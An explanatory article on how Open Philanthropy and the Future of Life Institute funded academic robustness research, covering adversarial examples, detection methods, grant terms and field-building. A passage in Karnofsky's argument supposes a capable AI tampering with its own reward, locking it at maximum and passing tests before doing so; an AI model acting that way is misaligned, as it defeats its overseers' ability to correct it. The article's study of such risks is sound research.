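# Philanthropic funding of academic robustness research for the sake of AI safety

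## What is robustness research, and who were the funders?

Robustness research is a branch of machine learning that studies why trained models fail on unusual or hostile inputs, and how to make those failures rarer. Computer scientists worked on it for purposes such as catching spam and malware well before anyone linked it to catastrophe. From 2015, a few philanthropic funders paid university researchers for this and related work because they feared that advanced AI might one day do harm on a global scale. The main ones were Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) and the Future of Life Institute. They wanted technical progress, and they wanted respected academics and their students to take up AI safety.

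### Adversarial examples and the worst case

A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into classes, such as photographs into "cat" and "dog". An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often imperceptibly, so that the model gets it wrong. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) describes one made for GoogLeNet, an image classifier, by moving pixel values up or down by 0.007, about the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record. GoogLeNet put the original and altered pictures in different classes, although a person could see no difference between the two.

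Adversarial robustness is how well a model performs when an attacker chooses its inputs within stated limits. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the goal as a single formula. For an attacker who may change each input value by at most ε (epsilon), it reads:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_{\infty}\le \epsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\right]$$

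Here x is an input, y is its correct label, and θ is the set of numbers inside the model that training adjusts. The loss L measures how wrong the model's answer is. The attacker changes the input by adding the δ that makes the loss largest. The designer then chooses θ to minimise the average of this worst-case loss over the data, where E denotes the average. Ordinary training leaves out the attacker and minimises the loss on the unaltered data.

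Tiny changes to many inputs can add up to change a classifier's answer. Suppose a linear classifier has 100 inputs, each with a weight of either +0.1 or −0.1. It multiplies each input by its weight, adds up the results to get a score, and answers "cat" if the score is above zero and "dog" if it is below. A picture of a cat scores +0.3, and an attacker may change each input by 0.05. If the attacker lowers the inputs with positive weights and raises the ones with negative weights, each change lowers the score by 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005. Together, the 100 changes lower it by 0.5, from +0.3 to −0.2, and the answer becomes "dog".

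Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically shifting the score by about 0.05, a tenth as much, so ordinary noise seldom exposes the problem. Goodfellow and colleagues gave the general rule that the score moves by ε times the average size of a weight times the number of inputs. With 10,000 inputs and weights of the same size, a change of only 0.0005 per input would shift the score as much as 0.05 does with 100. They also attacked a real linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s. Changes of 0.25, on a scale from 0 (no ink) to 1 (full ink), raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%, though people could still read the digits easily.

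Goodfellow and colleagues believed that deep neural networks fail for the same reason, since they behave almost linearly close to any given input. Their attack, the fast gradient sign method, treats the network as linear at that point and takes one step of size ε in the worst direction. The attack works on deep networks, but the explanation has held up less well. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) measured how far networks depart from linearity around an input and found more departure in the attack's direction than in a random one, which is nearly the opposite of what the linear explanation assumes. The adding up of many small input changes therefore only partly explains why deep networks fail, though it fully explains the failure of linear models.

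### Threat models and defences

A threat model states what an attacker knows, wants and may change. In the cat example, the attacker knows every weight, wants the wrong answer and may change each input by 0.05. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) argued that without a threat model, a claim of robustness is often either impossible to falsify or trivially false. Attack success rates also can't be compared across different threat models. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, makes the same point about newer systems.

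Research in this field commonly puts an artificial cap on the size of the change an attacker can make. A malware author, for example, can make large changes as long as the malware still runs. Carlini and colleagues defended the cap as a first test, because a model that fails against small changes will almost certainly fail against an attacker without the cap. A model that passes the test may still fail against such an attacker.

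Adversarial training means training a model on attacked inputs so that it learns to resist them. At each step, the researcher attacks the current version of the model and trains it on the altered inputs. Goodfellow and colleagues used this method to cut a network's error rate on attacked handwritten digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. However, a model may learn to resist only the attack used in training. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang noted in *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* (2018) that stronger attacks had later defeated models trained against the fast gradient sign method. Mądry and colleagues trained against a stronger attack, which takes many small steps while keeping the total change to the input within a set limit. They conjectured, but did not prove, that no other attack relying on the same kind of information would do much better.

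A certified defence comes with a proof that no attack within the threat model succeeds on a given input. For the linear classifier, the proof takes one line. The worst attack moves the score by exactly 0.5, so a picture that scores above +0.5 is safe and the cat at +0.3 is not. The exact calculation is far harder for deep networks, and in 2018 it could take hours for a single input even on a small network. Raghunathan and colleagues instead computed an upper limit on the damage an attack could do to networks with one hidden layer. Their network misread 4.2% of unaltered handwritten digits, and they proved that no attack changing each pixel by at most 0.1 could raise the error above 35%. The true worst-case error could be lower, because the method overestimates what an attacker can do. Such proofs cover only attacks within the threat model. *Position* (2025), a paper on certification and security,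 lists dangers outside their scope, including backdoors (hidden behaviours that an attacker plants in a model) and theft of the model.

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. Even without an attacker, a model trained on daytime road scenes may do badly at night. *AI Fellowship*, Open Philanthropy's description of its scholarships for doctoral students, relates the two kinds of failure by describing ordinary testing as a measure of robustness against a very weak "attacker", who has no aim and can only draw samples from a fixed distribution. Research on adversarial examples assumes a stronger attacker.

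### Robustness and alignment

Security is the obvious reason to study robustness, though Carlini and colleagues doubted that many real attackers would profit from, say, fooling a self-driving car. They gave another reason, closer to safety funders' worries. If a system fails one time in a billion, a million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of catching the failure. Someone who searches for it deliberately may find it, and if a capable searcher finds nothing, that is strong evidence that the failure won't happen by chance either.

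Alignment is the problem of making AI systems try to do what their designers intend, even when the systems are very capable. It may overlap with robustness because both concern behaviour in cases that training did not cover. A powerful system will encounter situations that its designers never tried, and if it has learned a slightly wrong version of what they wanted, the error is likely to appear there. Adversarial examples are evidence that models do learn concepts that differ from human ones. But the overlap may also be slight. Robustness research usually takes the goal as given, since somebody supplies the correct label and the loss measures the distance from it. In alignment, the hard part may be specifying the goal. Open Philanthropy gave the example of a system with the goal of maximising the money in a bank account, which could lead it to commit crimes. Making such a system robust would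 only make it pursue the wrong goal more reliably. Open Philanthropy cautioned applicants that not all work on reliability would be relevant to alignment.

### The funders

Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, set up the foundation Good Ventures in 2011. They write in *Our Story* that it has given more than $5 billion to causes ranging from malaria to AI. The foundation has no staff of its own, according to *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, Stanford PACS's account of a conversation with Tuna. It relies on Open Philanthropy to find and assess grants. Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between Good Ventures and the charity evaluator GiveWell, and became an independent organisation in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017).

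This division of labour explains why Open Philanthropy usually states on its grant pages that it "recommended" a grant. Because the same award can appear on both organisations' websites, anyone adding up the money could count it twice. For instance, Good Ventures' page *Stanford University — Support for Percy Liang* lists a grant of $1,337,600 that Open Philanthropy also lists.

In May 2016, Karnofsky announced in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016) that Open Philanthropy planned to make the risks of advanced AI a major priority that year, because he saw at least a 10% chance that AI as consequential as the industrial revolution would arrive within two decades. On 18 November 2025, Open Philanthropy changed its name to Coefficient Giving. It described the change as part of a plan to advise many more donors besides Good Ventures, and said it had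 supported AI safety since 2015 (Coefficient Giving, 2025).

The Future of Life Institute, a separate nonprofit, ran a competition for AI safety research grants in 2015, and Elon Musk supplied most of the money.

### How a university grant works

A research grant normally goes to a university, which manages it for a lab head, the academic who leads a research group and holds its grants. Much of the money pays for people. According to MIT (2026), a project's direct costs include graduate students' stipends, the pay of research staff and postdocs, some of the professor's own pay, equipment and travel.

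The grant for Percy Liang, a computer scientist at Stanford, is a typical example. Open Philanthropy intended it to support Liang and three graduate students for four years from July 2017, at roughly $320,000 to $350,000 a year. Its stated goals were to make technical progress, bring in younger researchers and establish AI safety as a field. Funders call the last two field-building. Some awards were much smaller. Open Philanthropy recommended $330,000 over three years, or $110,000 a year, for Dawn Song at the University of California, Berkeley, to study adversarial robustness "as a means to improve AI safety". MIT's *FAQ* on graduate support gives a doctoral research assistant's stipend as $51,226 for 2025–26, so the Song grant would have covered about two stipends a year at that rate, before tuition.

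Universities add a charge for overhead, which covers buildings, data storage, administration and other costs that belong to no single project. Federal agencies pay a lot of it. MIT's *FY27 Provisional Federal Research Facilities and Administrative (F&A) Rates* set the main on-campus rate at 62% from July 2026. The rate applies to only some direct costs, so overhead takes 29 cents of the average federal research dollar at MIT. Coefficient Giving's *Policy on Indirect Costs* allows universities no more than 10% of direct costs, and the limit was the same under the funder's old name. On $100,000 of direct costs, the philanthropic funder pays at most $10,000 in overhead, while a federal agency could pay up to $62,000. More of each philanthropic dollar therefore reaches the research group, about 91 cents if the university charges the full 10%, but the university has to cover the remaining overhead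 from other sources.

The terms of an award matter as much as its size. Stanford University's *Gift vs. Sponsored Projects and Distinctions from Other Forms of Funding* (1979), a policy that the university last revised in 2022, draws the line as follows:

| | Sponsored project | Gift |
|---|---|---|
| Research plan | The university commits to a specified statement of work | A proposal may describe activities but does not bind the researcher to a line of inquiry |
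| Money | Line-item budget; the university usually returns what it does not spend | Summary reports of spending |
| Results | The sponsor may have rights to reports, data or inventions | No deliverables |
| Overhead | Full rate, unless the university waives it | A separate infrastructure charge |

In everyday usage, a restricted grant is one that the recipient may spend only on a stated purpose. A gift to Stanford can also be restricted this way, so a donor can limit the money to "AI safety" and still have no say over which experiments the group runs. Donors sometimes write "grant" for what the university treats as a gift, so readers cannot tell from the label on a funder's website which terms apply. Open Philanthropy used both words for awards to Stanford. Fellowships instead support a named student. Stanford charges no overhead on them, and Open Philanthropy let its fellows take the money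 to another university or research group.

All of this leaves a lab head with a good deal of freedom. A professor who already studies adversarial examples could accept money for AI safety without changing their research. The new grant might pay a student whom a government agency would otherwise have supported. In that case, known as crowding out, the grant replaces other money and adds less research than its size suggests. Or the grant might pay for a student who would not otherwise have joined the group, or persuade the professor to try a problem that no other sponsor would fund. A grant's counterfactual impact is the difference between what happened with it and what would have happened without it, including any change in what researchers studied and who studied it. A list of awards and publications is not enough to measure that difference.

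## What did the Future of Life Institute's 2015 grants pay for?

In 2015 the Future of Life Institute awarded about $7 million to 37 teams, most of them at universities. About a fifth of the money went to research on making AI systems more reliable, and only about 3% to projects that dealt directly with hostile inputs. The rest funded work on AI policy, ethics, economics, education and ways of teaching machines what people value.

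### The competition

The programme grew out of a conference on the future of AI that the Future of Life Institute held in Puerto Rico in January 2015. Jaan Tallinn, a founder of both Skype and the institute, paid for the event, and 79 people took part. According to the institute's *2015 Annual Report* (2016), the conference led to an open letter with more than 8,600 signatures, a document on research priorities and a $10 million donation from Elon Musk. Musk said he gave the money because leading AI researchers agreed that safety was important.

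The Future of Life Institute based its request for proposals on the research priorities and offered about $6 million in a first round. The request, which appears in *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, grouped the questions for computer scientists under four headings. Verification concerns whether a system meets its formal specification, and validity concerns whether a system that meets it might still do something unwanted. Security means preventing deliberate manipulation, and control means keeping people in charge of a system once it is running.

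The institute gave priority to research that would keep AI safe even if it became far more capable than it was then. Applicants could also propose work on near-term problems if the solutions were likely to be first steps toward long-term ones. This opened the competition to academics who studied the failures of ordinary machine learning and had no particular view about superhuman AI.

The institute also wanted to pay for research that would otherwise not happen. It told applicants that good projects for its grants would generally be unlikely to get funding from companies, the National Science Foundation (NSF) or DARPA, the US military's research agency. Reliability research does not fit this rule well, because governments and companies also want reliable software.

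About 300 applicants asked for a total of $105 million. They sent short proposals by 1 March, and those the institute invited to continue sent full proposals by 17 May. Outside experts reviewed the full proposals, a panel ranked them, and on 1 July the institute announced the winners, about one in eight of the original applicants.

### Why Open Philanthropy added money

Musk had capped his contribution to the round at $6 million and required the institute to spend it at $2 million a year for three years. A one-year project would use only first-year money, so the institute could not fund short projects and still spend its whole budget.

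Howie Lempel, a programme officer at Open Philanthropy, read the first-round applications with help from Dario Amodei, one of its technical advisers. They concluded that $6 million would leave a number of promising proposals unfunded. Open Philanthropy told the institute around May that it planned to give at least $1 million, and settled on $1,186,000 after attending the review panel's meeting in June. That was enough to fund every proposal the panel had put in its strongest group.

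Open Philanthropy thought it very unlikely that the competition would have funded the extra proposals without its grant. It thought it "relatively likely" that some of the winning projects could have found money elsewhere, but doubted that most could. It did not see this as a major concern, because it also wanted the competition itself to succeed. It considered the competition the first set of grants aimed explicitly at mainstream academic work on AI safety, and thought that good applicants might lose interest in the subject if they were rejected.

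Eighteen months into the projects, Open Philanthropy estimated that about eight of the 37 had been below the cut-off when it decided to contribute. The institute might still have funded some of those without Open Philanthropy's money by making other awards smaller. Based on first-year reports, Open Philanthropy judged that six of the eight had gone fairly well and two had made less progress than expected. It also credited Amodei for four winning proposals that would probably have been eliminated in the first round if he had not argued for them.

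### The awards for reliability research

Nine of the 37 awards went to projects on reliability, anomaly detection, robustness or formal verification (proving mathematically that a system behaves as specified). The amounts below come from the annual report, and the aims come from the project summaries in the Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched*.

| Lab head | University | Award | Aim |
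|---|---|---|---|
| Percy Liang | Stanford | $255,160 | Make learning algorithms cope with new conditions and detect their own failures |
| Stefano Ermon | Stanford | $250,000 | Give guarantees on the accuracy of reasoning about probabilities |
| Thomas Dietterich | Oregon State | $200,000 | Recognise unfamiliar situations and act cautiously in them |
| André Platzer | Carnegie Mellon | $200,000 | Make it easier to prove that AI-controlled cars, aircraft and robots are safe |
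| Brian Ziebart | Illinois at Chicago | $134,247 | Avoid overconfident predictions on data unlike the training data |
| Fuxin Li | Georgia Tech | $121,642 | Predict when a deep network is going to be wrong |
| Alex Aiken | Stanford | $100,813 | Prove that software for probabilistic reasoning is correct |
| Benjamin Rubinstein | Melbourne | $98,532 | Build tools for finding weaknesses that attackers could exploit in learning systems |
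| Ramana Kumar | Cambridge | $36,750 | Build software for reasoning about AI systems that modify themselves |

The awards to these nine projects total $1,397,144. That is 20.8% of the programme's money, based on the 37 awards the institute listed, which add up to $6,704,830. The institute gave the programme's total as $7.1 million in its annual report and $6.5 million on its grants page. Its $1.5 million award to Nick Bostrom at Oxford, for a centre on AI policy, was larger than all nine combined.

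The share depends on which projects are counted. Arguably, the table could also include Bas Steunebrink's project on testing whether self-improving systems keep to their constraints and Michael Wellman's on protecting financial markets from the effects of AI traders, which would raise the share to 27%. Counting only the projects on how learning systems handle unfamiliar or hostile inputs (those of Liang, Dietterich, Ziebart, Li and Rubinstein) would lower it to 12%. Only Li and Rubinstein wrote about deliberately altered inputs in their summaries, and their two awards made up 3.3% of the total.

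Li's was also the only one of the nine projects to centre on deep learning, which was already the leading approach to image recognition. Open Philanthropy noticed that the winners as a whole included little deep learning, and suspected that the terms of the competition were part of the reason. The institute had told finalists that proposals for less than $100,000 stood a better chance, yet it wanted long applications. Some applicants from leading institutions with strong proposals dropped out between the rounds, but Open Philanthropy did not get to ask them why. Many of the winning projects ran for three years on an average of about $60,000 a year, less than Open Philanthropy would have expected a single graduate student to cost.

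### Detecting adversarial examples

Fuxin Li's project led to a method for detecting adversarial examples before a classifier acts on them. *Adversarial Examples Detection in Deep Networks with Convolutional Filter Statistics* (Li and Li, 2016) acknowledges two grants from the institute, one numbered 2015 and the other 2016. The second may be a continuation of the first, because the institute paid multi-year awards as a series of one-year grants. Fuxin Li had moved to Oregon State by the time the paper came out.

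The method relies on traces that an attack leaves inside the network. An image classifier gives each class a raw score and converts the scores into probabilities. Li and Li found that ordinary photographs had, on average, about one class with a raw score above 20, while only about one in a hundred attacked photographs had any class above that score. The network still gave one class a high probability in the attacked photographs, because probabilities depend on the gaps between scores and the attack had lowered the other classes' scores even further.

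Li and Li's first detector checked for odd values in parts of the network's internal signal that hardly affected its answer. It distinguished attacked images from ordinary ones with more than 99% accuracy. They abandoned it when they realised that someone who knew about it could erase those values and still get the wrong answer the attack was meant to produce.

The detector they published uses the network's filters, each of which responds to a particular visual pattern at every point in the image. For each filter, it records the lowest and highest responses, the quartiles, and a measure of how far the responses depart from those for normal images. At each layer of the network, a simple classifier then accepts the images that look normal and passes the rest to the next layer for a closer check.

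Li and Li trained the detector on 2,000 attacked images and 45,000 ordinary ones, then tested it on images it had not seen. It was right 83.4% of the time with AlexNet, a well-known network, and 90.7% of the time with VGG-16, a deeper one. Its accuracy was 97.3% on a kind of attack absent from its training, in which an evolutionary algorithm produces meaningless patterns that a network labels as objects with high confidence. In a separate experiment, Li and Li slightly blurred the attacked photographs by averaging each pixel with its neighbours. This raised the share of images with the correct class among the network's top five guesses from almost zero to 73%.

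These results have a serious weakness because none of the attacks took the detector into account. Li and Li argued that an attacker could not calculate how each small change to an image would affect their statistics, and that other ways of attacking were too slow for images of realistic size. But in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner tested ten detection methods, including Li and Li's, and found ways past all of them. They concluded that adversarial examples were much harder to detect than researchers had believed.

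The work that the institute paid for lasted less than a year as a defence. Its finding that some attacks leave traces is still useful. The work is also a useful early example of testing a defence only against attackers who did not know about it, a mistake the field made repeatedly.

### Estimating errors without labels

Liang's award was for work on distribution shift. Researchers normally measure a model's error rate by comparing its answers with the correct labels, but the data it is used on may be unlabelled. *Unsupervised Risk Estimation Using Only Conditional Independence Structure* (Steinhardt and Liang, 2016) showed how to estimate the error rate without labels for that data, under one strong assumption. The institute lists the paper among the programme's publications. That list is the main evidence for the funding, because the main text of the paper's June 2016 version doesn't mention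 a funder.

The assumption is that each input splits into three parts that are independent of one another once the correct label is known. For example, if you know that a handwritten digit is a 4, seeing the top of it would not help you predict the bottom. If a model scores each part separately and the three sets of scores agree, they are probably right, like three witnesses who agree without having spoken to each other.

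A simplified case shows how agreement reveals accuracy. Suppose there are two classes, and three classifiers each look at one part of the input. Classifier 1 is right with probability a₁, whichever class is correct, and the same goes for a₂ and a₃. Classifiers 1 and 2 agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their rate of agreement is

$$g_{12} = a_1a_2 + (1-a_1)(1-a_2).$$

Now let b = 2a − 1 for each classifier, so that b is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect accuracy. The equation then becomes 2g₁₂ − 1 = b₁b₂. The other two pairs give similar equations, and combining all three gives

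$$b_1^2 = \frac{(2g_{12}-1)(2g_{13}-1)}{2g_{23}-1}.$$

The right-hand side contains only rates of agreement, which anyone can count without labels. If classifiers 1 and 2 agree on 74% of inputs, 1 and 3 on 66%, and 2 and 3 on 62%, then b₁² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64, so b₁ = 0.8 and classifier 1 is right 90% of the time. The method needs three parts because two classifiers would give only one equation for two unknowns.

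The equation has a second solution, b₁ = −0.8, in which classifier 1 is right only 10% of the time. Swapping the names of the two classes leaves every rate of agreement unchanged, so no amount of unlabelled data can rule out the second solution. Steinhardt and Liang therefore had to assume that the model matches the correct labels better than it matches any reshuffling of them.

Earlier researchers had used this kind of reasoning to count right and wrong answers. Steinhardt and Liang extended it to the continuous losses that researchers use to train models. They wrote the average loss as

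$$R(\theta) = \mathbb{E}[A(\theta;x)] - \sum_j \pi_j \sum_{v=1}^{3} (M_v)_{jj}.$$

Here π_j is the share of inputs in class j, and (M_v)_{jj} is the average score that part v gives to class j when j is correct. The term A depends only on the inputs, so one can compute it without labels. One estimates π and M from the averages of the scores and of their products in pairs and triples, just as the accuracies above came from rates of agreement. Steinhardt and Liang proved that the amount of unlabelled data required depends on the number of classes, not on the size of the model. Halving the estimate's error takes about four times as much data.

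They tested the method on handwritten digits. To make sure the assumption held, they built each image from three different pictures of the same digit, taking every third pixel from each. They trained a model on 10,000 of these images, then changed the brightness of the test images by increasing amounts to imitate distribution shift. Their estimates stayed close to the true loss throughout. They also used the unlabelled test images to retrain the model. Retraining made the model worse when the shift was small, but when the shift was large, the retrained model did almost as well as one trained on labelled images of the same kind.

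Unlike the detector, this method comes with a proof, which holds even when the new data look nothing like the training data. Its practical value depends on whether real data ever split into three independent parts. Steinhardt and Liang called this assumption the most restrictive part of their framework, and an experiment on images built to satisfy it cannot show whether real data do. The method also offers little protection against an attacker, who could make the model look accurate by pushing all three parts toward the same wrong answer.

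### A first contact between academics and safety funders

The clearest sign of contact is Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild, a workshop at a leading machine learning conference in June 2016. Jacob Steinhardt, Dietterich and Liang organised it with Adrian Weller of Cambridge, another grant winner, and two researchers from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of superhuman AI. Participants discussed how to protect classifiers against attacks on their training data and inputs. Open Philanthropy thought the workshop had helped build the field.

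Dietterich was a valuable recruit because he was president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the field's main scientific society. He said the grant would "launch work on the 'unknown unknowns'", meaning features of the world that a system's designers had not anticipated. In February 2016 he gave his presidential address on robust AI, and that summer he took part in talks and workshops that MIRI co-hosted.

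The numbers of papers and events are weaker evidence of what the grants paid for. The institute told Open Philanthropy that the programme had resulted in 43 peer-reviewed papers and 87 workshops that grantees had organised or attended. But the 43 entries in the institute's published list include several working papers and a technical report from 2013, two years before the competition.

Daniel Dewey, who reviewed the programme for Open Philanthropy, thought four of the 37 projects were especially likely to help the field grow. He and his colleagues found nine others promising enough that Open Philanthropy might have funded them itself, and thought these nine were unlikely to have happened without the competition. The review does not name the 13 projects, so it is unknown how many were about reliability. Dewey had helped run the competition he was judging, and he had low confidence in his ratings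 because he had not studied the projects in depth.

After the review, Open Philanthropy was more worried that researchers would relabel their existing work as safety research without changing it. Some of the nine reliability projects show signs of continuing earlier work. Platzer proposed to extend KeYmaera, a verification tool he had already used to analyse a collision-avoidance system for aircraft. Steinhardt and Liang used software that Liang had written with another colleague in 2013. Steinhardt and Liang justified their work by the need for reliable machine learning, and Li and Li justified theirs by the danger of attacks on self-driving cars, robots and face recognition. Neither paper discusses superhuman AI. Still, researchers usually build new work on old tools, and the institute had asked applicants to explain how their proposals fitted into their current research.

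The competition may also have influenced government funders. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who won the largest project grant, persuaded the NSF to include language similar to the competition's in one of its calls for proposals, according to Open Philanthropy. An NSF official had contacted him partly because of the institute's open letter, so the letter may have mattered more than the grants.

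Some winners later received more money from safety funders. Liang's 2017 grant from Open Philanthropy was worth roughly four times as much a year as his 2015 award, assuming he spread the earlier money over three years. Open Philanthropy also funded two winners of 2015 education awards, the Center for Applied Rationality, a nonprofit that teaches reasoning skills, and SPARC, its summer programme for gifted students. Both had close ties to people worried about AI risk before they won the awards. Steinhardt, then Liang's co-author at Stanford, became one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers on AI safety. He too was interested in the subject before the 2015 grants. He was the named applicant for SPARC's award, and his proposal promised classes on AI's effects on society and encouraged students to consider careers in AI safety.

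## Why did Open Philanthropy fund mainstream machine learning researchers from 2016 to 2020?

In 2016 few leading machine learning researchers worked on the risks of advanced AI, and Open Philanthropy wanted to change that. It hoped its grants would produce useful findings, but it cared at least as much about attracting people to work on those risks. Outside experts had ranked the proposals in the 2015 competition, but Open Philanthropy now began to choose researchers itself. Between 2017 and 2019 it recommended about $4 million for four groups at Stanford and Berkeley, which studied subjects ranging from adversarial attacks to robots with badly specified goals.

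### Karnofsky's argument

Open Philanthropy looked for causes that were important, neglected by others, and tractable, meaning that useful work was possible. Holden Karnofsky, who then led Open Philanthropy, argued in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* in May 2016 that AI risk scored extremely well on importance and neglectedness and reasonably well on tractability.

His case for importance relied more on the size of the possible harm than on its likelihood. He used "transformative AI" to mean AI as consequential as the industrial revolution. He was only moderately confident that the chance of it arriving within 20 years was at least 10%, but highly confident that the chance was at least 1%. He worried about both misuse and accidents. Programmers might specify a different goal from the one they intended, or a system might fail to notice that its surroundings had changed.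 That last failure is a form of distribution shift, so reliability research was relevant to his argument from the start.

Karnofsky did not think a catastrophic accident was likely, because he expected people to take precautions, and he thought the AI systems of 2016 posed no such danger. But he compared causes by expected value, multiplying how much was at stake by the chance that it would matter, so a small chance of a global catastrophe could outweigh a large chance of a modest benefit.

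On neglectedness, Karnofsky acknowledged that AI research was a large field with plenty of academic and corporate money. Very little of that money went to reducing catastrophic risks. Most of the few organisations that focused on these risks had ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Karnofsky saw "fairly little intersection" between the people at these organisations and people with substantial experience in mainstream machine learning. He wanted leading machine learning researchers to play leading roles in thinking about the risks, but thought their field gave them little incentive to. Musk, who had supplied most of the money for the 2015 grants, had turned his attention to OpenAI, then a nonprofit AI laboratory. Karnofsky knew of no other private funder on that scale.

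Tractability had long been his biggest reservation. He used to think that AI methods would change so much before transformative AI arrived that early technical work would be useless. He gave that argument less weight once he believed that transformative AI might arrive within 20 years. In conversations with researchers, he had also learned of open problems that already seemed worth working on, such as making systems withstand, or at least detect, large changes in their inputs, and stopping a system from tampering with its own reward signal. A program that learns to play a video game has no way to tamper with its reward, but a more capable system that acts in the real world might discover that it could set its reward to the maximum and prevent anyone from changing it back, and it might pass every test before it discovered this.

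Karnofsky argued that the money might be well spent even if none of the research it funded succeeded. A field takes a long time to grow, and he thought philanthropists were well placed to give it steady support. If the important problems turned out to be different from the ones researchers were studying in 2016, more people would at least have the right technical background to work on them. He described increasing the number of such people as much of the near-term "overarching goal". But he thought the plan would work best if those people did good and plausibly useful work in the meantime.

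He warned that the effort could backfire. Publicity about AI risk might lead to premature regulation, which could turn researchers against the subject. Pushing particular lines of research without enough input and support from leading researchers might also make people take risk research less seriously. This helps explain why Open Philanthropy sought out eminent academics. It wanted their work but also needed their approval to avoid doing harm.

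To find out how such people felt, Karnofsky and his colleagues asked for 35 conversations with AI researchers they did not know well, and held 25. About three-quarters were with tenure-track academics or senior researchers at companies, and the rest were with students and junior researchers. Open Philanthropy had looked for sceptics but met fewer than it expected, and most people seemed broadly to support its aims.

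These conversations are fairly weak evidence that the researchers would take up the work. A few well-known people whom Open Philanthropy suspected of being sceptical declined to talk. Most of those who did talk had not thought much about the subject, and some may have been reluctant to discourage a possible funder. Agreeing with a funder's goals in a private conversation is also much easier than changing a research programme. Karnofsky said the conversations had made him and his colleagues slightly more positive about the plan.

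### Lessons from other fields

Open Philanthropy also looked for precedents in how other young fields had grown. Luke Muehlhauser, a staff member, studied several, which he chose partly because they resembled AI risk research in mid-2016. He announced his findings in *New Report on Early Field Growth* in April 2017, the month before Open Philanthropy's first large grant to Percy Liang.

The full report, *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth*, concludes that most of the obvious ways to build an academic field often work. These include paying for workshops, fellowships, professorships, research centres and grant competitions. Muehlhauser studied bioethics most closely. In the 1960s American doctors showed little interest in the ethical questions raised by new treatments such as heart transplants, and theologians and philosophers began to work on those questions full time. From the late 1960s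 through the 1970s, philanthropists and other early funders spent an estimated $10 million to $20 million on the new field. One of the centres they paid for, the Kennedy Institute of Ethics, had 20 full-time scholars and 55 graduate students within three years.

In a 1972 survey, none of the 94 American medical schools that replied required a course in medical ethics. By 1984, 84% of schools required one in medical ethics or bioethics. Muehlhauser had the impression that the field would have grown much more slowly without philanthropy, though he found it hard to be sure. He also thought the funders had been lucky to have such a large effect.

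Cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) and molecular nanotechnology (building things atom by atom) did much worse. Early advocates of both courted the public before doing much technical work, and they disparaged scientists in neighbouring fields, who then tried to keep them out. Cryobiologists, for example, barred cryonics advocates from their professional societies, according to a history by one of the advocates. Karnofsky feared this sort of hostility. But Muehlhauser cautioned that both fields may have stayed small simply because their central claims were doubtful.

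Bioethics is an imperfect precedent for Open Philanthropy's plan, because outsiders built the field around questions that doctors had not taken up, whereas Open Philanthropy wanted established experts to take up the subject. Law and economics, as Muehlhauser describes it, is a closer precedent. The field applies economic reasoning to legal questions, and its main organiser, Henry Manne, ran economics seminars for law professors and federal judges. He also set up a fellowship to put economics students through law school, and 16 of its 33 fellows went on to academic jobs.

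All these cases concern whether a field grew, not whether it solved its problem. People still argue about whether the rise of bioethics was good. A field of AI safety could likewise gain professors, students and conferences without making AI any safer.

### From argument to grants

Daniel Dewey, the programme officer in charge of Open Philanthropy's work on AI risk, explained the strategy in a 2017 talk, *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*. He thought transformative AI was much more likely to turn out well if experts had already spent years studying its long-term effects and criticising one another's ideas than if hardly anyone had made a career of the subject. He also wanted a goal he could measure. A funder can track whether a field is growing, but can't rerun history to see which grants prevented a catastrophe. Dewey admitted that growth might turn out to be the wrong aim.

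He thought academic machine learning already had people with the right skills but lacked a community working on AI safety. Students need professors who can supervise them, professors need students who want to work on the subject, and both need workshops where they can meet. Each is hard to establish without the others, so Open Philanthropy tried to fund all three. In 2016 it recommended $5,555,550 over five years to launch Stuart Russell's Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence at Berkeley. *UC Berkeley Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016)* argued that an academic centre could help establish AI safety as a field and make it easier for researchers to learn about it.

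Open Philanthropy also recommended $6,771 for a workshop on machine learning and computer security at NIPS, a major machine learning conference, and $3,500 for best-paper prizes at a workshop called "Towards Trustworthy Machine Learning". Dewey considered workshops a good way to build a community because machine learning researchers publish mainly at conferences. He also hoped to start a fellowship for doctoral students.

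The larger awards to lab heads mostly paid for a few students at a time. The yearly figures below are simple averages.

| Lab head | Award | Average per year | Planned work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percy Liang, Stanford | $1,337,600 over four years (May 2017) | $334,000 | Robustness, verification, uncertainty and instructions in natural language |
| Sergey Levine and Anca Dragan, Berkeley | $1,450,016 over four years (October 2017) | $363,000 | How badly specified objectives make robots misbehave |
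| Dan Boneh, Stanford | $100,000 (2018) | No term given | Machine learning security, with his student Florian Tramèr |
| Jacob Steinhardt, Berkeley | $1,111,000 over three years (December 2019) | $370,000 | Robustness, learning human values and combining people's preferences |

Liang's grant is the best documented. In March 2017 Open Philanthropy gave him $25,000 so that he could spend time discussing a larger award, as it explained in *Stanford University — Percy Liang Planning Grant*. Dewey called this approach "personal, hands-on" and thought it necessary because Open Philanthropy's interests were unusual and hard to communicate. Two of its technical advisers then reviewed Liang's proposal and recommended the grant, although they disagreed with him and with each other about the value of some parts.

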